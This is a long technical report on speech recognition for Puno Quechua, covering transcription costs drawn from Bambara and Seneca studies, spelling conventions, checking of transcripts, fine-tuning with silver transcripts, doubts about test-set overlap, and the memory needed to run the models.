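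The Puno collection is narrowest in its subject matter. Volunteers can give a sentence several topic labels. The farming and food label applies to 99.5% of the read recordings and health care to 78%, but finance applies to only 0.4%, and transport and technology to none. Elwin Huaman and Jorge Huaman Quispe supplied all but two of the accepted sentences, so the collection also reflects their vocabulary and phrasing.

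A recogniser trained on these sentences would probably recognise speech about potatoes and coca leaves well and struggle with bank transfers or bus times. Tests on read speech can hide this weakness if they reuse the training sentences. Common Voice's own split into training and test sets contains 2,067 recordings, the same as the number of accepted sentences, so it apparently uses each sentence only once. This makes the test fair but leaves out more than 90% of the accepted recordings.

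In their 2025 paper, Huaman and colleagues called for more community members to write sentences, which would broaden the topics and style. A few dozen people writing fifty sentences each would roughly double the collection. People who speak Quechua but don't write it could dictate their sentences to someone who does.

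## Transcribing the recordings and what it costs

Only 14.7% of the spontaneous Puno Quechua speech that Mozilla Common Voice released in March 2026 had a checked transcript, which Huaman and colleagues attribute to low written literacy in Quechua. They used unchecked machine transcripts of the rest as training data, but a person still has to correct those before anyone can rely on them. Based on figures from Bambara, a West African language in a similar position, correcting the remaining 30 hours would take one person about half a year of full-time work.

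### Who can write the language

Each spontaneous answer in Quechua on Common Voice needs two people who can write the language. One transcribes the answer, including repetitions and sounds such as "mm", and the other checks the transcription.

In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) sort mainly oral languages by how many people write them. The middle group, which includes Bambara and Wolof, has fairly stable spelling and some books and official documents, but only a handful of people write these languages with ease. Puno Quechua seems to belong in this group too. Diarra et al. put most African languages that have a writing system in a lower group, with no writers and few or no readers.

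Southern Quechua also has competing spellings. It has three vowels, but *i* and *u* sound more like *e* and *o* next to the consonant *q*. The alphabet that Peru's education ministry made official in 1985 uses three vowel letters, while the Academy of Cusco Quechua promotes five, so the word for "mountain" can be *urqu* or *orqo*. Bolivia adopted nearly the same standard as Peru but writes *j* for *h*. Cardenas and colleagues say that the official spelling has not spread widely, which leaves many speakers unsure how to write their language.

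This caused trouble for Siminchik, the radio collection. Its website had no spell checker, so volunteers' misspellings went into the transcripts. The team used a language model to pick the more probable of each clip's two transcripts, then corrected the chosen ones by hand. Software can convert one consistent spelling into another, as the University of Zurich's *Automatic Normalization through Morphological Disambiguation* does for Southern Quechua. But that tool can't analyse misspelled words, so it leaves them unchanged.

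Dialect differences also make transcription harder. A transcriber from Ayacucho, whose variety doesn't distinguish *tanta* from *t'anta*, may leave out apostrophes that a speaker from Puno would consider essential. Bambara transcribers told Diarra and colleagues that they struggled with subtle dialect differences and with matching sounds to a script they rarely use.

### Hours of work for each hour of speech

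Commercial firms quote 3 to 6 hours of work to transcribe one hour of English audio, according to Diarra and colleagues, who also cite a 2024 review that gives 14. Prud’hommeaux and colleagues give 40 hours for linguists who transcribe endangered languages word by word, and 60 for those who write down each sound. Much of the time is spent replaying the audio. *Connecting Automated Speech Recognition to Transcription Practices* (Billings, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025) reports that transcribers of Nasal, a language with about 3,000 speakers in Sumatra, often play each short stretch five to ten times.

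An earlier Bambara project also needed about 60 hours of work for each hour of audio. Ten trained people spent about 600 hours in total transcribing ten hours of storytelling by griots, who are traditional oral historians. That figure comes from unpublished notes, and the English figure comes from firms that sell transcription, so neither is a careful measurement.

Diarra and colleagues therefore measured the ratio at RobotsMali, a laboratory in Mali's capital, Bamako. The lab had recorded 612 hours of people answering spoken questions. Software removed the long silences and cut the speech into segments averaging 2.2 seconds, and the lab's recogniser drafted a transcript of each. Ten people with native-level Bambara then listened to the segments and corrected the drafts, so the study measured correction rather than transcription from scratch. The drafts were poor. The recogniser got at least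 43% of the words wrong on test recordings from the same collection (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025, *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*).

In 25 working days the ten transcribers corrected 53.6 hours of audio. With an eight-hour day, the labour ratio is

(10 people × 25 days × 8 hours) / 53.6 hours of audio = 2,000 / 53.6 ≈ 37

Diarra and colleagues give 36 hours of work per hour of audio, and the difference hardly matters for planning. The assumption that transcribers worked eight hours a day matters more. They worked at home, and the software logged how long each person had the program open, which averaged from 5 to just over 15 hours a day. If they had worked that whole time, the ratio would be about 42, but nobody knows how much of it they spent working.

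People working at home in Mali had power cuts and poor internet connections, so the researchers watched three of them work in an office for a day to see what they could do in better conditions. Their ratios were 35.5, 29.6 and 26.2, an average of about 30. Diarra and colleagues conclude that ordinary conditions add 20% to the work. Three people on one day is weak evidence for that, especially since one of them corrected exactly as many segments per hour in the office as at home. But 30 to 36 is the best available range for planning.

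In a project with ten Bambara transcribers, all nine who answered a survey had been to university, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, since Malian schools teach in French. The fastest of the ten transcribed three times as many segments per logged hour as the slowest. Segments longer than 15 seconds were much harder to transcribe than short ones.

The same laboratory later got lower ratios. For the radio recordings in *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau*, Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025) let transcribers write numbers as digits and relaxed the spelling rules. Seven people corrected transcripts for 39.3 hours of audio in about 1,260 hours, or about 32 hours of work per hour of audio. The researchers speculate that the looser rules saved the time, but they didn't test this.

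Better drafts seem to have helped more. After the lab trained its recogniser on 98 hours of corrected speech, it got about 29% of words wrong on the test recordings. Transcribers then corrected 45 hours of speech in roughly 800 hours, or about 18 hours of work per hour of speech (the reported figure is 17). Some of that gain may come from practice, since no transcribers were correcting the old drafts over the same period for comparison. People may also accept more mistakes when a draft looks good.

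| Kind of work | Labour ratio | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| English, professional | 3 to 6 | Transcription firms |
| Endangered languages, by linguists | 40 to 60 | Survey of linguists |
| Bambara storytelling, from nothing | 60 | Team's own estimate |
| Bambara, correcting poor drafts at home | 36 to 37 | 53.6 hours of audio, ten people |
| Bambara, correcting poor drafts in an office | About 30 | Three people for one day |
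| Bambara radio, correcting drafts under looser rules | 32 | 39.3 hours of audio, seven people |
| Bambara, correcting better drafts | About 18 | 45 hours of audio |

### A budget for the Puno recordings

The cost of transcription is

cost = *H* × *R* × *w*

where *H* is the number of hours of audio, *R* is the labour ratio and *w* is the hourly wage. For Puno's 30 untranscribed hours, the Bambara ratios give 30 × 30 = 900 hours of work at the low end and 30 × 36 = 1,080 at the high end. Ten people working eight-hour days would need 11 to 14 days, if Puno has ten people who can write Quechua well and are free to do it.

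At an illustrative wage of $5 an hour, which is not a Peruvian pay rate, the work would cost $4,500 to $5,400. English recordings of the same length would take 90 to 180 hours and cost $450 to $900 at the same wage.

Low wages can hide how much more labour it takes to transcribe Quechua than English. American firms charge $90 to $180 to transcribe an hour of English audio, or about $30 per hour of work. At $5 per hour of work, transcribing an hour of Quechua audio costs $150 to $180, which is within the same range. If Quechua transcribers earned $30 an hour, the 30 hours of audio would cost $27,000 to $32,400 to transcribe.

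This budget may be too high for Puno. Huaman and colleagues found that the largest Omnilingual model got 11.1% of words wrong on spontaneous Puno Quechua, so transcribers could start from much better drafts than the ones in Mali. At 18 hours of work per hour of audio, the 30 hours would need 540 hours of work. The Bambara hours also exclude long silences, which made up about 30% of the original recordings, while the Puno total includes any pauses in people's answers.

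The budget covers only one pass through the recordings and leaves out recruitment, training and a second check. A team can get a better estimate by timing its own transcribers on the first two or three hours of audio and using their ratio of transcription time to audio length in the formula. If people only want to search an archive, sparse transcription would avoid much of the expense.

### The Seneca experiment

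Steven Bird had doubted that correcting inaccurate drafts saves time, and in 2021 Prud’hommeaux and colleagues tested this. They recruited ten people, none of whom spoke Seneca as a first language. Five were members of the Seneca community who had attended an adult immersion programme, and five were linguists or linguistics students, some of whom knew little Seneca.

Participants worked with two clips of about 45 seconds each, from a recording of Sandra Dowdy, a Seneca elder who founded an immersion programme for young children. They all transcribed the first clip unaided and, after a break, corrected a recogniser's draft of the second. The recogniser was trained on only four and a half hours of speech, and its draft had a word error rate (WER) of 50.7%. Participants reported their own times, and the researchers compared the transcripts with a careful one by a near-fluent speaker who did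 not take part in the experiment.

Correcting the draft took 31.4% less time on average than transcribing without it. The linguists saved 47.3% and the community members 15.5%. Only one person was slower with the draft, a community member who had never used the transcription program before. All ten participants had a lower word error rate with the draft, by 15.2 percentage points on average, but one student who knew very little Seneca still finished with more wrong words than the draft had contained.

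The exact percentages are unreliable. Each clip had only about 70 words, so one wrong word changes a person's WER by about 1.4 points. Everyone worked unaided first, so by the second clip they had got used to the speaker's voice and the task. Everyone also had the same first clip and the same second clip, and the second may have been easier, although it had slightly more words. These flaws could explain some of the gain, but probably not a saving of almost half among the linguists.

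Four of the five linguists preferred correcting the draft. All but one of the five community members preferred to work unaided, although three found the draft easier. One advanced learner said that transcribing alone "really tests my knowledge and understanding of the language". Another enjoyed following the story, and a third wanted to "gain a good ear" for Seneca. One would use drafts for children's stories translated into Seneca but not for ceremonial recordings, where working from scratch meant "fully absorbing the meaning".

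These are good reasons to work unaided. The learners were transcribing partly to improve their Seneca, and starting from a draft means they do less of the listening themselves. A project that counts only the hours saved would mistake their wish to learn for resistance to technology.

### Later trials

Prud'hommeaux and colleagues planned a second timed study with a more accurate recogniser. Other groups have since run their own trials, all very small.

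The Nasal experiment is the best designed. Two community members who had transcribed the language for years worked on two excerpts of two and a half minutes, with and without a draft, and the researchers varied the order. The drafts had WERs of 54% and 60%, worse than the Seneca draft, but correcting them was 11% to 32% faster than transcribing from scratch in all four comparisons. The gains were larger when the draft came second, after the transcriber had heard the excerpt, which suggests that the fixed order in the Seneca experiment exaggerated its result. Both transcribers preferred the drafts because they had to replay the audio less. They are also co-authors of the paper and, unlike the Seneca learners, still had many hours of recordings to transcribe for a dictionary.

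*Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* reports that drafts made by speech recognition helped two people transcribe Ikema, the Okinawan language, 19% and 23% faster, which means they spent 16% and 19% less time. Each had a draft for a different half of the same recording. Without a draft, the one who had worked on Ikema for 19 years needed about six minutes per minute of speech. The other, who had been learning it for less than a year, needed about 17. Experience therefore made far more difference than the drafts did.

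Studies with weaker comparisons report larger gains. A linguist working on Yan-nhangu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, needed five minutes per minute of speech when correcting drafts, compared with about 15 before, according to *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025). But the test covered four minutes of speech, and the earlier pace was estimated, not timed. For Neo-Aramaic, *NoLoR* (2024) reports speed-ups of up to 6.3 times on long, difficult recordings. Its developers also noticed that when they worked from a draft, they tended to assume too early that they had finished, and left mistakes they had to correct later.

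Published estimates of time saved also depend on what the researchers count as work. In the New Zealand interview study, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, a recogniser transcribed 12 hours and 42 minutes of audio in five hours, which the researchers estimated was under 1% of the time needed by hand. Their estimate leaves out checking and correcting the transcripts, which is nearly all the human work.

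A speech recogniser can sometimes help even if it wasn't trained on the minority language. In recordings of the Aboriginal language Muruwari, the speaker also comments in English, and an ordinary English recogniser drafted the transcripts of those comments. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora* (2022) reports that this cut the work on a half-hour recording by 20%, from 2.95 hours to 2.36. The same method could help with Quechua interviews that contain long explanations in Spanish.

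Together, the trials support using drafts for large backlogs, even when the drafts are poor. Research on widely spoken languages, reviewed by Prud’hommeaux and colleagues, found that slow transcribers gain the most and that drafts help less when a word has many wrong letters. That is encouraging for Quechua, where the largest Omnilingual model got only 1.9% of characters wrong on spontaneous speech, so many corrections would be a letter or two. But somebody who hasn't seen a draft should write the transcripts used to test a recogniser, because a transcriber who overlooks the recogniser's mistakes will make it seem more accurate than it is.

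### Writing the spelling rules

Most projects discover only after transcription has begun that they need rules for it. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku Media's staff started transcribing its te reo Māori archive without an agreed spelling. Their language experts then wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers, how closely to follow the speaker's exact words, where to look up unfamiliar words and where one utterance ends. Older native speakers pause often, so the transcribers started a new segment only after a complete thought.

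Without rules, two competent people can produce very different transcripts. The two Ikema transcribers disagreed with each other on 46% of words, though on only 17% of characters. One wrote as single words what the other split in two, and one often left out the speaker's repetitions. Even the choice of script can cause trouble, since some Ikema speakers find the Japanese-based one that the researchers chose hard to read. A Quechua team should settle at least the following before it pays anyone:

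1. Three vowels or five, and whether to write the apostrophes and *h*'s that distinguish *tanta*, *t'anta* and *thanta*. The team should accept the distinctions that local speakers make, whatever the standard of a neighbouring variety.
2. How to write Spanish words. In its main collection, RobotsMali used a Bambara spelling for a French word if the dictionary had one and the speaker pronounced it the Bambara way, as with *paseke* for *parce que* (because). Transcribers replaced other French words with a tag. For the radio recordings they wrote French words in French. The tag is quick, but it throws away words, such as the names of medicines, that a clinic's recogniser needs.
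3. Digits or words. Writing "35" is faster than *kimsa chunka pichqayuq*, but it doesn't show whether the speaker said the number in Quechua or in Spanish.
4. Whether to write hesitations, repetitions and shortened words as the speaker said them. RobotsMali's rules were to write what the speaker said and not to correct grammar.

Looser transcription rules leave more work for whoever trains the recogniser. When the RobotsMali team first trained on its radio transcripts, the WER rarely fell below 70%, because transcribers had handled numbers, tags and French inconsistently. Software fixed much of this by making the numbers uniform and removing most of the tags, and the best recogniser reached a WER of 37%. But software can't reliably repair spelling that varies between transcribers, as it did in Siminchik, so it's worth being stricter about the alphabet than about digits and punctuation.

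### Checking the transcripts

Projects differ widely in how much they spend on checking transcripts. At Te Hiku, one person transcribes each recording, a senior language expert reviews every transcript, and the two discuss any passage that is hard to make out. Two projects that recorded people with speech impairments in Akan, a language of Ghana, had two people transcribe every clip independently. In *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025), the linguists first had to agree on how to spell English words and newly coined Akan ones. In *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (2026), the transcribers helped write the transcription rules and worked in batches of 500 clips, and the research team then compared each pair of transcripts.

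Having two people transcribe each recording independently is the best way to find mistakes, but it doubles the transcription time. For Puno, the two sets of transcripts would take 1,800 to 2,160 hours, before anyone compared them. Checking a sample takes less time. In *Oral to Web*, the Bangladesh project, ten linguists transcribed speech in 41 languages over four months, and an adjudicator checked a sample from each. If a reviewer in Puno redid one clip in ten at the transcribers' pace, that would add 90 to 108 hours.

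Spot checks are better at finding a transcriber who has misunderstood a rule than at finding isolated errors. A sensible plan for Puno would be to have everyone first transcribe the same half-hour of audio, compare the results and rewrite any rule that people applied differently. After that, one transcriber per clip and a sample check should be enough for training data. The few hours set aside for testing should have two independent transcripts.

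### Pay, volunteers and learners

Puno's organisers relied on volunteers, which works for reading a sentence aloud. Splitting 900 to 1,080 hours of transcription work among all 151 contributors would mean six or seven hours each, and few of them can write Quechua well enough to do it. Volunteers can transcribe a lot, as in Siminchik, where 432 people transcribed 97 hours of recordings twice. But if they worked as slowly as the first Bambara project, this took them about 11,600 hours, or 27 hours of unpaid work each.

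A project that pays its transcribers, as RobotsMali did, should pay them by the hour, not by the clip. If paid by the clip, the slowest Bambara transcriber would have earned a third as much per hour as the fastest, and a noisy clip or an unfamiliar accent can slow anyone down. Paying by the clip also rewards people for accepting a draft without listening carefully, a mistake the Neo-Aramaic team caught itself making.

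Learners are the other source of labour. Young adults learning Seneca transcribed most of the speech that trained the recogniser in the experiment, and they got language practice from it. In Puno, the obvious candidates are students at the regional university who speak Quechua but have never learned to write it. A teacher would need to review their work, but the project would leave more people able to write the language. It would make sense to let the students transcribe unaided at first, as most of the Seneca learners wanted to, and to give the recogniser's drafts to paid staff who are trying to finish the backlog.

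## Training a recogniser on a few hours of speech

With only ten transcribed sentences, a community can get rough transcripts from an existing model. With about an hour of transcribed speech, it can start to train its own recogniser. Untranscribed recordings also help, either through more pre-training or with transcripts generated by another recogniser.

### Ten examples and no training

With one of Meta's Omnilingual models, the user can supply up to ten short recordings with their transcripts, and the model tries to transcribe a new recording in the same spelling. Keren and colleagues trained it on exercises that each contained several transcribed recordings and one more recording in the same language, which the model had to transcribe. After training on more than a thousand languages, it can do the same for a language it wasn't trained on. The user doesn't need to train it further, because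 its parameters don't change.

To test the method, the team kept 32 languages out of the transcribed training data. Without examples, the better of two standard models had a mean character error rate (CER) of 26.3% on them. Five examples brought this down to 17.6%, and ten, the most the team tried, to 14.4%. One of the languages was German. For *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), a model without examples wrote *vas komt als nekstes*, while the model with examples wrote *was komt als nächstes*. The first attempt already had the sounds nearly right, so the examples mostly improved the German spelling.

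German is a fairly easy case because the model had trained on related languages. The encoder's pre-training covered more than 1,600 languages and may also have included untranscribed speech in some of the 32. Recognition could be much worse for a language with unusual sounds and no close relatives in the training data.

Choosing examples close in meaning to the new recording cut errors by up to 11% compared with choosing at random, so a clinic should use examples about health. But in one check, the model still got between 10% and 16% of characters wrong even when its examples were five copies of the recording it had to transcribe, each with the correct transcript.

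That is too many errors for dictation or subtitles, but it may be good enough for first drafts. Transcribers of Ikema, the Okinawan language, worked faster with drafts from a recogniser whose CER was about 21%. A team can use the method to speed up its first hour or two of transcription and then use those transcripts for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on ten minutes to ten hours

A team fine-tuning a model has to decide how many of its parameters to change. Changing all of them lets the model fit the new language closely, but with very little data it may memorise the recordings instead of learning patterns that carry over to new speech. An adapter, a small set of extra layers placed inside the model, reduces this risk because training changes only those layers.

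*Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (Liang and Levow, 2025) compares the two approaches on 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes of fieldwork recordings in five languages, including Upper Napo Kichwa, a Quechuan language spoken in Ecuador. For Meta's MMS recogniser, Liang and Levow trained an adapter of about 2 million parameters and left the other billion unchanged. For XLS-R, the encoder that Romero and colleagues also used, they adjusted all 300 million.

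MMS made fewer errors than XLS-R when trained on less than an hour of speech, but XLS-R did about as well with between one and two hours. Both improved more slowly after the first hour, and Liang and Levow suggest an hour as a practical target for anyone starting from nothing. MMS had an advantage because it had already learned to transcribe more than 1,100 languages, whereas XLS-R had only been pre-trained. But the models also differ in size and in how they were trained, so it is unclear from this experiment how much each difference contributed.

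An hour of speech isn't enough for every language. Transcripts of Cicipu, spoken in Nigeria, use 93 distinct characters because they mark tone and nasal vowels, compared with 33 for Upper Napo Kichwa. After training on ten minutes of Cicipu, both models got nearly every character wrong.

Liang and Levow tested the models on the speakers they had trained on, because a field linguist usually works with a few people and wants accurate transcripts of their speech. This is the right test for transcribing more recordings of the same people, but it overstates how accurate the models would be on new speakers.

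Even with more data, a larger model isn't necessarily better. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* compares three models fine-tuned on the 6.33-hour Ikema collection. The character error rate was 14.8% for XLS-R with 300 million parameters, 20.3% for XLS-R with a billion, and 19.0% for MMS. The smallest model took about 10 hours to train, and the others took more than 50. The larger models processed four recordings at a time during training instead of 16, which may have reduced their accuracy. Most of the recordings are of one man, so even the best model is largely a recogniser for his voice.

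Keren and colleagues fine-tuned models on 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of transcribed speech each. For small models, they recommend starting from one that can already transcribe many languages rather than one that has only been pre-trained. On Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, the smallest model reached a character error rate of 2.9% when it started from the transcription model and 7.2% when it started from the pre-trained one, and the first run took a sixth as many training steps. On Puno Quechua, with 9.9 hours of speech, the rates were 1.7% and 2.1%. A run like this takes about an hour on 32 graphics processors and would take much longer on one.

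### Accuracy by hours of data

The results for those 11 languages varied widely. Upper Sorbian had 9.1 hours of training speech and Eloyi, a Nigerian language, had 7.6, yet no model got below 29% CER on Eloyi.

The largest Omnilingual model is much more accurate in languages for which it had more training data. Keren and colleagues report a mean character error rate (CER) of 3.13% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech and 18.0% for the 546 with fewer than 10 hours. Only 195 of those 546 had a CER below 10%, compared with 841 of the 881 languages with 10 to 50 hours.

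Part of the jump at ten hours probably comes from the kind of speech in each group, so ten hours is not necessarily a threshold. Many languages owe most of their hours to a few people reading religious texts in good recording conditions, and the tests use similar recordings. The languages for which Meta commissioned spontaneous speech averaged just under ten hours each. One of the team's large models had a character error rate of 3.1% on the readings and 20.8% on the commissioned speech, so a language can score well because its test is easy.

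The team also measured what natural speech adds in thirteen languages that already had other recordings in the training data. On the newly collected speech in those languages, a model trained without any of it had a CER of 39.5%, and a model trained with it had 11.5%. A project that already has many hours of recorded reading would probably gain more from a few hours of conversation than from more reading.

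Older results for the Americas show the same weak link between hours and accuracy. In the 2022 competition that Romero and colleagues won, their Kotiria recogniser was trained on about 30 hours of speech and had a CER of 36.6%. Their Guarani recogniser was trained on less than an hour and had a CER of 15.6%. Quechua, with about 12 hours of training speech, had the lowest CER of the five languages at 12.1%, but 49% of its words were wrong.

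Inconsistent transcripts can make even a large collection of speech less useful for training. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) adapted an NVIDIA recogniser to three Kenyan languages. The word error rate was 34.0% for Dholuo, 43.0% for Kikuyu and 68.7% for Kalenjin, whose system is still unfinished. Gatere argues that a language with hundreds of hours of speech can remain difficult if transcribers spell words differently or if labels for coughs and noise end up in the text as words. The scores may overstate the recognisers' accuracy, since Gatere consulted the test sets repeatedly during development and used some Kalenjin test material to choose the final model.

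### Continued pre-training on untranscribed speech

Most communities have more audio than transcripts. Continued pre-training uses that audio by repeating the model's original pre-training on recordings in the target language only. As before, the encoder has to identify hidden stretches of sound. The team then fine-tunes the model on its transcribed hours as usual. XLS-R learned from 128 languages, so continued pre-training trains it further on the sounds that matter in one of them, such as the three kinds of *t* in southern Quechua.

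The method makes most sense for a community with a radio archive and few people who can write the language. Liang and Levow cite a project on Sakhalin Ainu, an Indigenous language of the far north of Japan and Russia, that reduced errors considerably by using about 234 hours of audio this way. They expect smaller gains from the few hours a typical linguist has. The method requires the same consent as any other training, because the speakers' voices shape the model even when nobody transcribes the recordings.

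### Silver transcripts

Another way to use untranscribed audio is to transcribe it with an existing recogniser, then train a new model on these "silver transcripts" as if a person had written them. This can work despite the recogniser's mistakes if they are scattered. If the recogniser gets a suffix right nine times in ten and its errors vary, most of the new model's training examples are correct. The added audio also contains many more voices and words than the recordings transcribed by people.

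If the recogniser always writes *tanta* when people say *t'anta*, a model trained on its transcripts will learn the same mistake, and adding more of these silver transcripts will only reinforce it. A fluent speaker should read a sample before training and look for errors that repeat.

The method therefore suits a language that already has a fairly good recogniser. Some teams keep only the transcripts with the highest confidence scores, or use the new model to transcribe everything again and repeat the training. For a language that no recogniser handles well, the silver transcripts may be too poor to help, and the team would do better to pay for a few more hours of human transcription.

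### The Puno Quechua experiment

In May 2026 Huaman and colleagues published a test of all three kinds of training on Puno Quechua. They had 36 hours of transcribed speech, 30.5 of read sentences and 5.5 of spontaneous answers. Another 30 hours of spontaneous speech had no checked transcripts, so they transcribed it with Meta's largest Omnilingual model. They used 65 hours of Puno audio for continued pre-training.

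They fine-tuned three small models: XLS-R, OpenAI's second-smallest Whisper model, and a version of wav2vec 2.0 pre-trained only on English. A newly attached decoder starts with random settings, and its early corrections can damage what the encoder has learned, so they kept XLS-R's encoder fixed for the first 10,000 of 20,000 training steps. When training without silver transcripts, they used each checked spontaneous recording three times so that read speech would not outnumber the spontaneous recordings as heavily.

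The table gives the WER of the XLS-R models and of two Omnilingual models that the team used without further training. The last column gives results on an out-of-domain test, meaning speech of a kind that the fine-tuned models were not trained on.

| Model | Read sentences | Spontaneous answers | Radio and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Omnilingual, ready-made | 26.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
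| Small Omnilingual, ready-made | 25.9% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| XLS-R, 36 transcribed hours | 2.06% | 13.6% | 35.5% |
| The same, with continued pre-training | 1.19% | 13.6% | 35.0% |
| XLS-R, with silver transcripts | 4.36% | 6.68% | 28.9% |
| XLS-R, with both | 2.11% | 3.15% | 27.4% |

Continued pre-training alone helped only with read sentences. Silver transcripts alone halved the errors on spontaneous answers and also helped with radio and social media, but they roughly doubled the errors on read sentences. Combining the two gave the best results on spontaneous answers and on radio and social media. Huaman and colleagues suggest that continued pre-training matters less once silver transcripts are available, but in their results, adding it cut the remaining errors by about half on both read and spontaneous speech.

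Correcting the same 30 hours by hand, instead of using silver transcripts, would take one person about half a year. Pre-training on many languages also helped. After fine-tuning, the English-only model did fairly well on read Quechua, with a WER of 5.84%, but its WER on radio and social media was 54.2%, compared with 35.5% for XLS-R.

A small model trained for Puno Quechua beats Meta's much larger one by a wide margin in the first two columns of the table but loses in the third. Adding silver transcripts lowered the fine-tuned models' error rates on radio and social media from 35–55% to 27–50% (the paper's text attaches these ranges to the wrong groups), but none of them matched either of the Omnilingual models in the table.

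### Repeated sentences and familiar voices

The very low figures for read speech are hard to trust fully. Huaman and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 25% for decisions during development and 5% for testing, but they don't say whether any sentences or speakers appear in both the training and test data.

The Mozilla Common Voice collection has about eleven accepted recordings of each sentence. If the team divided the recordings at random, a test recording would have about ten others of the same sentence, each with a 70% chance of being in the training data. The chance that none of them was is

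0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Practically every test sentence would then have been in the training data, read by somebody else. A model could get a WER near 2% partly by learning the sentences themselves, which wouldn't help with a sentence it had never met.

The team could have avoided this by using Common Voice's own test set, which uses each sentence only once. That set has 679 recordings, or about 0.9 hours, while the team's test of read speech lasts 1.53 hours, so the team evidently split the data itself.

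The spontaneous answers don't repeat sentences, but the same voices are likely to recur, since the collection averages 66 recordings per person. Unless the team split the data by speaker, most people in the test would also be in the training data, including the silver part. The 65 hours used for continued pre-training are nearly the whole collection, so they probably include the test recordings, though without their transcripts.

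The test of spontaneous speech is also short, at about 16 minutes (0.27 hours), or roughly 56 answers at the collection's average length. Mozilla Common Voice provides a test set of 364 answers for the same collection, which would have given a more reliable result.

The team also tested the two groups of models on different recordings. It scored the ready-made models on samples of 1,000 recordings each of read and spontaneous speech, and the fine-tuned models on its own smaller test sets. The gap between 11.1% and 3.15% therefore reflects differences in the recordings as well as in the models.

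The model trained on silver transcripts did much better than the Omnilingual model that produced them, which is a little surprising. A real improvement is possible because the fine-tuned model also learned from human transcripts and picked up their spelling. Some of the gain could also come from testing on voices that were in the training data, but a test on new speakers would be needed to show how much.

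Omnilingual's score on read sentences may make it seem less accurate than it is. It got 26.6% of words wrong but only 6.2% of characters, and it did better on spontaneous answers, which are usually harder. Huaman and colleagues suggest that sentences of three to five words give the model too little context. Punctuation might also be a cause. One test sentence is *Chayqa mana pantay hampin.* If the recogniser left out the full stop and the scoring program counted it, 25% of the words would be wrong but only 4% of the characters. The paper doesn't say whether the team removed punctuation before scoring. In Meta's own test on Puno Quechua, the same type of model got 1.3% of characters wrong, but on different recordings.

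A fine-tuned recogniser that has learned 110 people's voices and a few thousand sentences could still be very useful for transcribing the rest of what those people recorded. The first two columns of the table show how well it does that, but they give little indication of how well it would transcribe new speakers.

### Why radio and social media matter most

A recogniser will usually not have been trained on the voice of someone who phones a clinic, or on the sentences they say. The call may come from a market or a minibus, and the caller will talk about whatever the problem is, perhaps partly in Spanish. Radio and social media clips aren't phone calls, but they are closer to this than sentences read from a screen. They are also the only part of the experiment where the ready-made and fine-tuned models were tested on the same recordings.

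On this test the best fine-tuned model got 27.4% of words wrong and the largest Omnilingual model 23.7%. Neither is nearly good enough for a service that acts on unscripted speech without checking, and the 3.15% in the next column would badly mislead a clinic about what to expect.

The ranking of the two models is much less certain than the general level of error. The test is only about 16 minutes long. At a guessed rate of about 90 Quechua words a minute, it contains around 1,400 words, and the gap between the models is about 50 words. One or two fast talkers or noisy clips could account for that.

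Fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar speech because training keeps adjusting its settings to fit the recordings at hand. The Puno recordings were mostly short sentences about farming and health, read by young women. Keren and colleagues found a related effect when they left one source of recordings out of the training data. On Common Voice recordings, a model trained on them had a CER of 19.6%, a model trained on everything else had 33.5%, and a model trained only on religious readings in the same languages had 43.4%. Training on several kinds of recording improved accuracy even on a kind missing from the training data.

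For Puno, this suggests adding radio, phone calls and recordings from noisy places to the training data, even if only a few hours of each. The team has started to transcribe material from the media. It could also add noise to its existing recordings or change their speed, as Liang and Levow recommend for small collections. The Omnilingual model could produce silver transcripts of radio speech too, but it would get nearly one word in four wrong, so they would be much rougher than those for the spontaneous answers.

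SIMBig's 2026 competition on Puno Quechua may settle some of these questions. SIMBig planned to release new test recordings, without transcripts, on 30 September and announce the results at its conference at the end of October. Teams can't have trained on those transcripts, but the test will show how well recognisers transcribe unfamiliar speakers only if its speakers and sentences are also new.

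Huaman and colleagues compared only dedicated speech recognisers. General-purpose AI models that accept audio are another ready-made option. Before training anything, a team can try one on an hour of its own recordings, provided the speakers have agreed to a company receiving them.

### Running the recogniser on a phone or a village server

A model has to fit in the memory of the device that runs it. Huaman and colleagues put the need at about 30 GB of graphics memory for the largest Omnilingual model and 2 GB for their own best one. The first figure is actually the size of the download. According to Meta AI's *Model Card for omniASR-LLM-7B*, running the model takes about 17 GB. The difference comes from how the computer stores each setting:

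7.8 billion settings × 4 bytes ≈ 31 GB

7.8 billion settings × 2 bytes ≈ 16 GB

The files store each of the model's parameters in four bytes, but Meta ran the model with two bytes per parameter, which leaves a little over 1 GB of memory for the audio and the calculations.

A model that needs 17 GB of memory won't run on phones or most home computers. The small Omnilingual model in the table needs about 5 GB, though its decoder still has 1.2 billion parameters. Its word error rate on radio and social media was 24.4%, almost the same as the largest model's and slightly better than the fine-tuned model's. A lighter Omnilingual model with the simple CTC decoder runs in about 2 GB, but its word error rate on the same test was 41.0%.

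On a phone, 2 GB is still a lot, because the recogniser shares memory with everything else that is running. Storing each setting in one byte would shrink the Puno model's 317 million settings to about 0.3 GB. This technique, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Huaman and colleagues plan to use it for voice typing on phones but haven't reported results. Laptops can run a recogniser more easily. The Ikema recogniser takes up about 1.2 GB and runs inside the program its transcribers already use, so they can get drafts without an internet connection.

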